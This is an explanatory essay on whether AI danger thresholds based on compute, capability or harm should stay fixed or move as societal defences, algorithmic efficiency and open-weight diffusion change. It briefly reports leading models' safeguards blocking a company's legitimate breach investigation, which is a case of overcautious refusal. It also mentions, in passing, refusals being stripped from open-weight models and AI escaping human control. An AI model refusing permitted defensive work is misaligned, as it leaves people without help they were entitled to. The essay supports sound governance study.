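# Should AI risk thresholds stay fixed or move as society's defences improve?

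## What thresholds for dangerous AI are and why their level is disputed

In AI governance, a threshold is the point at which a model triggers extra duties for its developer. The developer may have to tell a regulator, test for dangerous abilities, guard the model against theft, or keep it off the market. Governments and AI companies have set most of these thresholds since 2023. If a threshold stays fixed after banks, hospitals and software firms have learned to withstand an ability, developers go on withholding it and everyone else loses its good uses. But raising a threshold while the danger remains could turn an ability that can still help someone cause mass deaths into an ordinary product feature.

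People who set or revise a threshold rarely know whether they are closer to acting too early or too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while acting late may leave people exposed.

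### What the lines measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. In American bank regulation, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and gets closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A bank with $249 billion is not necessarily safe, but most risks rise gradually and a rule needs a cutoff. The cutoff also has to be based on something measurable, which may be only loosely related to the risk itself. For AI, the candidates are computation, ability and expected harm, each closer to what matters than the one before but harder to measure.

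A **compute threshold** is set at an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI model. A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. The steps are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 of the chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 FLOP.

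Lawmakers favour compute thresholds largely because they are easy to administer. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, an outsider such as the company renting out the chips can check it, and a developer who cuts it to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model. An early estimate matters because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, a law can hardly demand care in how a developer handles training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

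However, compute is a crude measure of danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU figure, and that similar biological tools could be very useful to someone developing a weapon. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which precautions their developers must take.

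Those tests belong to the **capability threshold**, or red line, which is defined by something a model can do. AI developers mostly use this kind in their own safety policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the usual form as an if-then commitment, in which protections Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the company will delay the model if they are not. One of Karnofsky's examples is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Developers can set such thresholds because they have the model and can test it. They also need them, because a FLOP count doesn't show which protections to build, and a model that excels at finding software flaws needs different precautions from one that excels at virology.

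Many red lines depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 10 novices in 100 could finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 25 in 100 could finish it with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The search engine is the baseline in this example, meaning the tools the model is compared against. Two companies could get this same result and disagree about whether 15 points is too many. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but doesn't specify an amount, which makes consistent enforcement difficult.

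Safeguards are the measures a company must take once a model crosses a threshold. Some act on the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Others protect the model's weights from theft. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. A developer may defend its choice of safeguards in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

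Most of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without the company's filters, and a small team can often remove its trained refusals cheaply. A company can withdraw a closed model the same day it finds a problem, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so setting its threshold too high has lasting consequences.

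### Lines drawn at harm

A **risk threshold** states directly how much harm is too much, without using a proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

Older industries have set numerical risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

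AI has little accident data of that kind and an enormous number of ways to go wrong, so any risk estimate relies on modelling and expert judgement. Heim and Koessler would therefore use risk estimates to inform decisions about safeguards, but not yet to determine them. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that definition only partial credit because OpenAI does not explicitly link it to its capability thresholds.

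A risk threshold helps clarify the argument over fixed thresholds, even if nobody can yet calculate it. A country that never changed its tolerance for harm would still have reason to raise a capability threshold when its defences improved, and to lower it when attackers multiplied or the defences decayed. If it kept the capability threshold fixed, the risk at that threshold would change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that capability thresholds mostly indicate that a harm is possible, and often leave out the conditions that determine how likely it is. Karnofsky's criteria are an exception, because they require that the potential damage stay high despite the countermeasures people would take once they saw the capability. Karnofsky suggests that fraud might not meet this requirement, since early incidents could push banks to improve detection before the losses grew very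 large.

### How society's defences change the danger

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define societal adaptation as a reduction in the expected harm from a given capability at a given degree of spread. The model and the people who have it stay the same, so the reduction must come from changes elsewhere. They compare this with climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

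Their framework describes a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use succeeds and causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Refusals, staged releases and access limits act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later steps.

A criminal might use a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are messages tailored to trick a particular employee into giving away access to a company's systems. *Avoidance* makes this harmful use harder or less attractive, for example by making employees' names and contact details difficult to find. *Defence* lowers the odds that the emails work once they are sent, for example by training staff to recognise them. *Remedy* limits the harm after an attack succeeds. For example, a hospital with backup power can keep treating patients after hackers take down the electricity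 grid.

In theory, the effects of different defences multiply. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year, one in 50 succeeded and each success cost £100,000, the yearly damage would be £2 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would cut the damage to £250,000, without any change to the model or who can use it. Real attackers change their methods in response, so the gains are unlikely to multiply this neatly.

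Adaptation isn't automatic either. Bernardi and colleagues use the word "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep spotting new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work, and they acknowledge that this process can be slow. Governments took decades to act on the harms of smoking after those harms were widely understood. AI develops faster than that, and some damage may be permanent by the time a response arrives.

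In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. The most advanced models are expensive and few companies can build them, but the cost of matching any given level of performance drops steeply, often within a couple of years. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast. The argument covers only people misusing AI, not AI systems that escape human control, a problem nobody has experience with.

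### What "moving a threshold" can mean

The simplest way to move a threshold is to change the number, and raising it loosens the rule because fewer models cross the line. A fixed threshold here means one that keeps its level until someone decides to change it, and both the EU and California have provided for such decisions. The law firm Orrick reports in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that California's law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature. A moving threshold is meant to rise or fall with technology, defences or the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler describe one that would always equal a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date.

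A fixed compute threshold does not hold capability constant, because algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields, rises as methods improve. An ability that once took 10^26 FLOP may later take 10^25, so models that have it can fall below the threshold.

A threshold can also move without any change to its wording if the baseline changes. Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. The result depends on what they compare the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date and the company's own previous model among the options. If ten successive releases each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points,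 every one looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but the tenth adds twenty points compared with the tools available in the year before the first release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Outsiders have difficulty seeing it because developers are inconsistent about stating which baseline they use, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found in a review of their policies.

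Two proposals disagree about which models an open-weight release should be compared with. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base scrutiny on how a release compares with the best closed models, with light treatment for anything well below them. Under that rule, a model whose abilities stay the same would face fewer checks each year as the best closed models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying a new open-weight release by comparing it with earlier ones, which it calls "a slippery slope". The first approach is reasonable if an attacker could get equivalent help elsewhere, but it becomes circular once that help comes from models that developers released on the same reasoning.

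Finally, a developer can keep both the line and the baseline and change the safeguards that crossing the line requires. *Silent Revision* (2026), a comparison of successive versions of developers' safety policies, describes one policy that had promised not to release externally any model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome. The later version allows deployment if the developer has put in place and validated measures that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The change may be sensible, because a dangerous ability is not very dangerous behind a safeguard that works, but safety then depends entirely on whether the safeguard works. GovAI reports that some companies go further and reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Under those policies, a change in the baseline can weaken the safeguards without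 moving the line.

### The case for each side

The case for fixed thresholds is that a threshold restrains a company only if the company cannot change it when complying becomes expensive, and that the people best placed to announce that defences have improved are often those who would profit from a looser threshold. If they are wrong, society may be unable to take back a model released under the looser threshold or undo the harm, whereas it can always relax a threshold that proves too strict.

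The case for moving thresholds is that a given AI ability gets cheaper to develop every year. A threshold fixed at that ability therefore applies to ever smaller companies and eventually to private individuals, and enforcing it becomes more invasive and less effective. Regulators and developers would do better to use the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, to build defences, and then to concentrate restrictions on the abilities those defences cannot yet handle.

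## How the danger of one level of capability changes over time

An AI capability becomes more dangerous over time as more people gain access to it, and less dangerous as society learns to withstand it. Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation with the capability's spread held constant, which leaves out the first trend. Someone setting a threshold has to weigh the two trends against each other, and a simple model helps.

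### A model with three terms

If each ill-intentioned user with access to a capability makes one attempt a year, the expected harm in a given year is the number of those users, times the chance that an attempt succeeds against current defences, times the harm per success. Falling prices raise the number of users. Adaptation mostly lowers the chance of success and the harm per success.

The table gives two invented cases. The harm per success stays the same throughout, so the expected number of successes is enough to compare them.

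| Invented case | Users with access | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended, before | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Well defended, after | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Poorly defended, before | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Poorly defended, after | 50 | 1.5% | 0.75 |

The number of users grows tenfold in both cases, so defences must cut the chance of success to a tenth of its original value to keep expected harm constant. In the well-defended case, they cut it to a twentieth, and expected harm halves. In the poorly defended case, they cut it only to three quarters, and expected harm rises to seven and a half times what it was.

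Suppose a regulator accepts the original level of harm in each case and wants to keep it there. In the well-defended case, expected successes would return to 0.5 if each of the 50 users had a 1% chance of success. The regulator can therefore raise the capability threshold to the stronger ability that would give attackers that chance against the new defences. In the poorly defended case, each of the 50 users can have only a 0.2% chance if expected successes are to return to 0.1, so the regulator has to lower the threshold to a weaker ability. It could also leave the threshold alone and require safeguards that limit the ability to six of the 50 users. Neither lowering the threshold nor requiring safeguards helps if all 50 have already downloaded the model.

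The numbers would be hard to obtain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people use AI. Averages can also mislead. If the original five users in the well-defended case still succeeded 10% of the time and the 45 newcomers always failed, the average chance of success would drop to 1% without any improvement in defences. A regulator who credited the drop to better defences would badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

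### Cheaper access for many, better models for a few

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the number of users tends to grow. Developers get more performance for the same money over time because a dollar buys more computation and algorithms become more efficient. Training a model to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

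These improvements have an *access effect*, in which a fixed level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it, and a *performance effect*, in which a fixed budget buys higher performance. Suppose a large AI company trains the first model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Later a mid-sized firm can afford to train a model that does the same, and eventually an individual can. By then, the same improvements have helped the large company train a considerably more capable model. Its budget has probably grown as well. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the compute used to train leading language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020.

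The leaders could use this advantage to provide defences before the older ability spreads, for example by finding and fixing flaws that weaker models will later be able to exploit. The trend that brings in more attackers would then also lower each attacker's chance of success.

Pilz, Heim and Brown give several reasons why this might not work. The leaders' advantage is large against an individual but small against a hostile state. It also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, where models passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The leaders can then still run more copies of their models than anyone else, but the models are no better. Some abilities may favour attackers even when the defender has the better model. Defenders with a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. AI companies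 also may not build defensive tools unless governments pay them to, and some of those tools would need access to sensitive networks or private messages.

Training costs matter less once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, because attackers then only have to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after. On a set of hard science questions, the price fell fastest for scores in the top band, by 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

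Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Its estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold across tests and levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they counted the cost of running the whole test. Newer models often cost less per word but produce many more words while working out an answer.

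Meanwhile, the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This fits the account by Pilz, Heim and Brown, but it also means the strongest defensive tools may go to banks and software companies while a small hospital uses older ones.

None of these figures measures how fast the number of attackers grows. Most people don't want to attack a hospital at any price, so a tenfold price cut would not necessarily produce ten times as many attempts. A price cut matters most where cost had been stopping attackers.

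### How attack and defence scale

Defenders benefit from cheaper AI as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment by the same proportion. Their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws suggest that such growth favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

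An attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an army can go round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. The German army bypassed them in the Second World War. While a defence has gaps, extra resources help the attacker exploit them, but with enough investment the defender can close them all.

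Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each finds 10%, the attacker knows of 9 flaws, on average, that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. So if AI makes flaws steadily easier for everyone to find, the danger could rise before it falls, and a threshold that tracked the danger would have to tighten before it could loosen.

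This depends on defenders spending the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will gain an advantage over a company that invests nothing. In the example above, a computer whose owner never installs the fixes remains open to all 99 flaws the attacker has found.

Not every conflict follows the pattern, either. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence probably doesn't, though defence against swarms of drones might. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They also warn that work on defensive AI can speed up attacks, since criminals can use the same tools that software companies use to find flaws.

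*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That seems right for deciding which research to fund, but a regulator deciding whether to loosen a threshold still needs to know how well defenders are doing now.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

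Toner argues for using the adaptation buffer because it gets harder over time to keep any one ability out of terrorists' hands. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. A government can more easily track the most advanced AI, whatever it can do, because it only ever has to watch a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But dangerous help with hacking or bioweapons is a fixed ability, so Toner expects restrictions on it to do little more than delay its spread.

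Toner sees two ways to get more of that time. Developers can delay wide access, for example by keeping their newest models private. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders start work before attackers can use them. In 2025, Toner judged that AI help for novices trying to make known pathogens was already foreseeable enough for defenders to start.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures the buffer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about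 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at its developer's advertised price, while a closed model with similar results cost $12.50.

Other measurements give broadly similar answers:

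- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking in October 2026.
- For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.
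- *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret.

The last result suggests that public tests may make open-weight models look closer than they are. Even so, all these figures are between four and ten months. Many of these models need more computing power than a household has, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the leaders within a year.

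A software company can fix a serious flaw in four months, but retraining the staff of every hospital in that time is much harder. A universal flu vaccine, one of the defences Toner suggests, would almost certainly take years. Toner also warns that several new threats may arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

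Narayanan and Kapoor are more hostile than Toner to nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies are nearly unenforceable because many organisations already know how to build capable models and criminals can ignore licensing rules.

They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secure, a single leak can undo it. And when many products rely on the same few models, one weakness affects them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

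Their alternative is resilience, which includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and incentives for software developers and other defenders to adopt AI. Most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open model releases, so that defenders have good tools, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if such a thing is possible.

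Kapoor and Narayanan offer a precedent in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Fuzzers, which test software by automatically feeding it unusual inputs, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defence, partly because a company has fuller access to its own software than an attacker does. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were rough, recalling 15-year-olds who took down major shopping sites and search engines. Still, the precedent is encouraging for software, where a defender can run the attacker's tool first and fix what it finds. It is less relevant to biology, where their argument relies instead on the materials, equipment and practical know-how that an attacker would still need.

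Resilience is hard to fund and organise, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments' record so far is "underwhelming". Legislators have to find money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies have to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. If a government loosens its threshold in expectation of this investment and the investment never comes, it will be in the poorly defended case, with ten times the attackers and nearly the same chance of success. This is a strong reason to base thresholds on existing defences rather than planned ones.

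Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that restrictions are no substitute for defences, since one breakthrough in cheap training could undo the restrictions, and the damage would be greater in a society that had neglected its defences. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

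The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Toner supports delaying open releases of new capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They disagree with anyone who expects restrictions to hold indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gain at a few months at most, which is roughly consistent with the measured lags, and that time is useful only if someone spends it building defences.

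### When the danger falls

A given AI capability becomes less dangerous when defences improve faster than access to it spreads. This requires someone to have a fix first. Software developers can usually write one once they know about a flaw, but a better model doesn't guarantee a fix in every field. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of a toxin that has no cure.

The fix also has to reach users, and until it does, it may make things worse by showing attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the same attack will cost $100 to $200 a year later, so any given delay in updating will become more dangerous.

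Attackers must also have no easy alternative. In the well-defended case, the chance of success fell to 0.5%, but that figure is only useful if it describes the attackers' best remaining method. If they could switch to one that works 3% of the time, 50 users would succeed 1.5 times a year, three times the original number. For example, a bank that has learned to catch AI-written emails may still be vulnerable to a cloned voice on the phone. Measuring only the emails' success rate would make the ability look far less dangerous than it is.

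Finally, the harm from a single success has to be limited. The well-defended case still produces 0.25 successes a year, or one every four years on average. If each costs a bank £1 million, the bank can absorb the loss and improve its defences before the next one. But if each could start a pandemic, one every four years would be intolerable, and the regulator should not loosen the threshold just because the rate used to be one every two years.

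## Training-compute thresholds and what pushes the number up or down

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to define which models they cover. A regulator who has decided which abilities society can withstand must therefore estimate how much compute it takes to produce them, and that amount changes as training methods improve. As a result, a compute threshold can become too high or too low even if no ability becomes more or less dangerous.

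### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since put the 10^26 threshold into law.

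| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Notify the government; report on security and red-teaming |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Publish safety information; report critical safety incidents |

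EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds "no strong technical basis" for these definitions. Heim and Koessler attribute the gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26 to which models each government wanted to cover. In 2024, the largest models had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American order set its threshold just above them so that the government would hear about the next generation, whose abilities were hardest to predict. The EU also wanted to cover the best models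 of the day, which arguably showed early signs of some dangerous abilities. Both thresholds therefore reflect the size of the largest models at the time, and nobody had shown that danger begins at either one.

The case for the biological figure is even weaker. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, because data quality matters much more there and researchers have not established how ability grows with compute. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories. Even a threshold of 10^23 operations would have missed AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 to train.

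### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Better algorithms push the number down because a developer needs less compute to reach the same ability. If an ability requires 10^26 FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in three years it will require 1/27 as much compute, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with that ability would then be below the European threshold as well as the American ones.

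The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |

Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These figures can't go directly into the table, because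 loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and OpenAI measured it only on text from its own codebase. But a regulator who relied on the efficiency trend from before 2026 would be taking a risk.

The same improvements are also a reason to raise the threshold. As it becomes cheaper to train a model with a given ability, more startups and academics can do so. Lowering the threshold to keep covering that ability places duties on more of them and gives the regulator more developers to supervise. A revenue test like California's relieves small developers without changing the compute threshold, but a startup with little revenue can still train a dangerous model.

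Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^26 operations, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Heim and Koessler therefore say that raising the threshold because chips got cheaper would reduce the regulatory burden but increase the risk to society. The EU's AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for changing its threshold, which Heim and Koessler suspect may reflect a misunderstanding.

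Their point is about the risk from each model. The total risk can still grow as more people get such models, so falling chip prices are, if anything, a reason to keep the threshold where it is.

### Knowledge, defences and threats

Heim and Koessler's first reason for changing a threshold is better knowledge about which models are dangerous. Governments cover models above a certain size because those models might be dangerous, but many may turn out not to be. If tests clear them, governments can raise the threshold. But the 2025 tests that led several companies to add safeguards against biological misuse were not reassuring, and results like these are a reason to keep the threshold low.

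Societal adaptation also pushes the number up. If efficiency triples yearly, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that tracks one fixed ability must fall 27-fold in three years. But defences might improve enough in that time for society to live safely with a stronger ability, one that would have taken 10^27 FLOP at the start and now takes a 27th of that, about 3.7 × 10^25. The threshold would then fall by a factor of less than three. It could stay at 10^26 only if society could live safely with an ability that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, and it could rise only if defences improved even more.

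Worsening threats push the threshold down. Malicious people may become more numerous or more skilled, or AI may help attackers more than defenders. Heim and Koessler say that a threshold needs to fall no faster than algorithmic efficiency improves, but this holds only if defences at least keep pace with threats. In the poorly defended case in the previous section, the danger of a single ability rose more than sevenfold. A regulator in that position would have to lower the compute threshold faster than efficiency improved, to cover weaker abilities than before.

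A regulator can look up chip prices and count the developers above a compute threshold, but has to estimate how much society's defences have improved. Arguments for raising the threshold to reduce the burden on developers will therefore usually be supported by better data than arguments for raising or lowering it because the danger has changed.

### How many models cross 10^26

No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed the order. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

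The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly because the threshold becomes a shrinking share of the largest training run. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, two years after a model first crosses the threshold, the largest run would use 16 times the threshold, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would also cross it. After five years, about a thousandth would be enough. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers more models throughout. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

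The Center for Data Innovation takes the projection to show that a rule written for a handful of systems will soon impose audits and reports on a couple of hundred, many of which pose no catastrophic risk. That describes the burden fairly, but a model can be far behind the leaders in 2030 and still have every ability that worried governments in 2023. Whether 200 is too many depends on what those models can do and what defences exist by then.

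The projection also depends on developers continuing to use more compute for each model, which outsiders have had little information about. Companies generally keep their training compute secret from competitors. Governments know little more, because existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify those figures. Cloud companies could check some of them against their own records, but this option is largely unused.

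### Ability that pretraining does not account for

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Their reasons were that the later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and that counting them would have made companies that adapt other developers' models recalculate the total repeatedly. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that such enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one pretrained with 2 × 10^26.

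More recent evidence strengthens the case for counting compute used after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would therefore encourage companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning instead. California avoids this problem because, as Orrick reports, it also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A recital in the EU's AI Act also favours a cumulative count.

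Even a complete count of training compute omits the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better with more steps. Someone trying to find a flaw in a program could let such a model work for hours, or run many copies and keep the best result. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP might then outperform a larger one that answers immediately, though only the larger one crosses the American threshold.

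Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, also weakens the connection between compute and ability. The large model's developer may have used 10^26 FLOP to discover how to solve certain problems. The small model learns from the finished solutions, which takes a fraction of that compute. It usually won't match the large model at everything, but it may match it at the one task an attacker cares about. If a different company trains the small model, the original developer's duties don't automatically apply to that company.

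New York's law originally covered distilled models explicitly, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The EU's recital counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which could include the compute used to produce the large model's outputs. That would still be much less than the compute used to train the large model.

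### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took considerably less. He then confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

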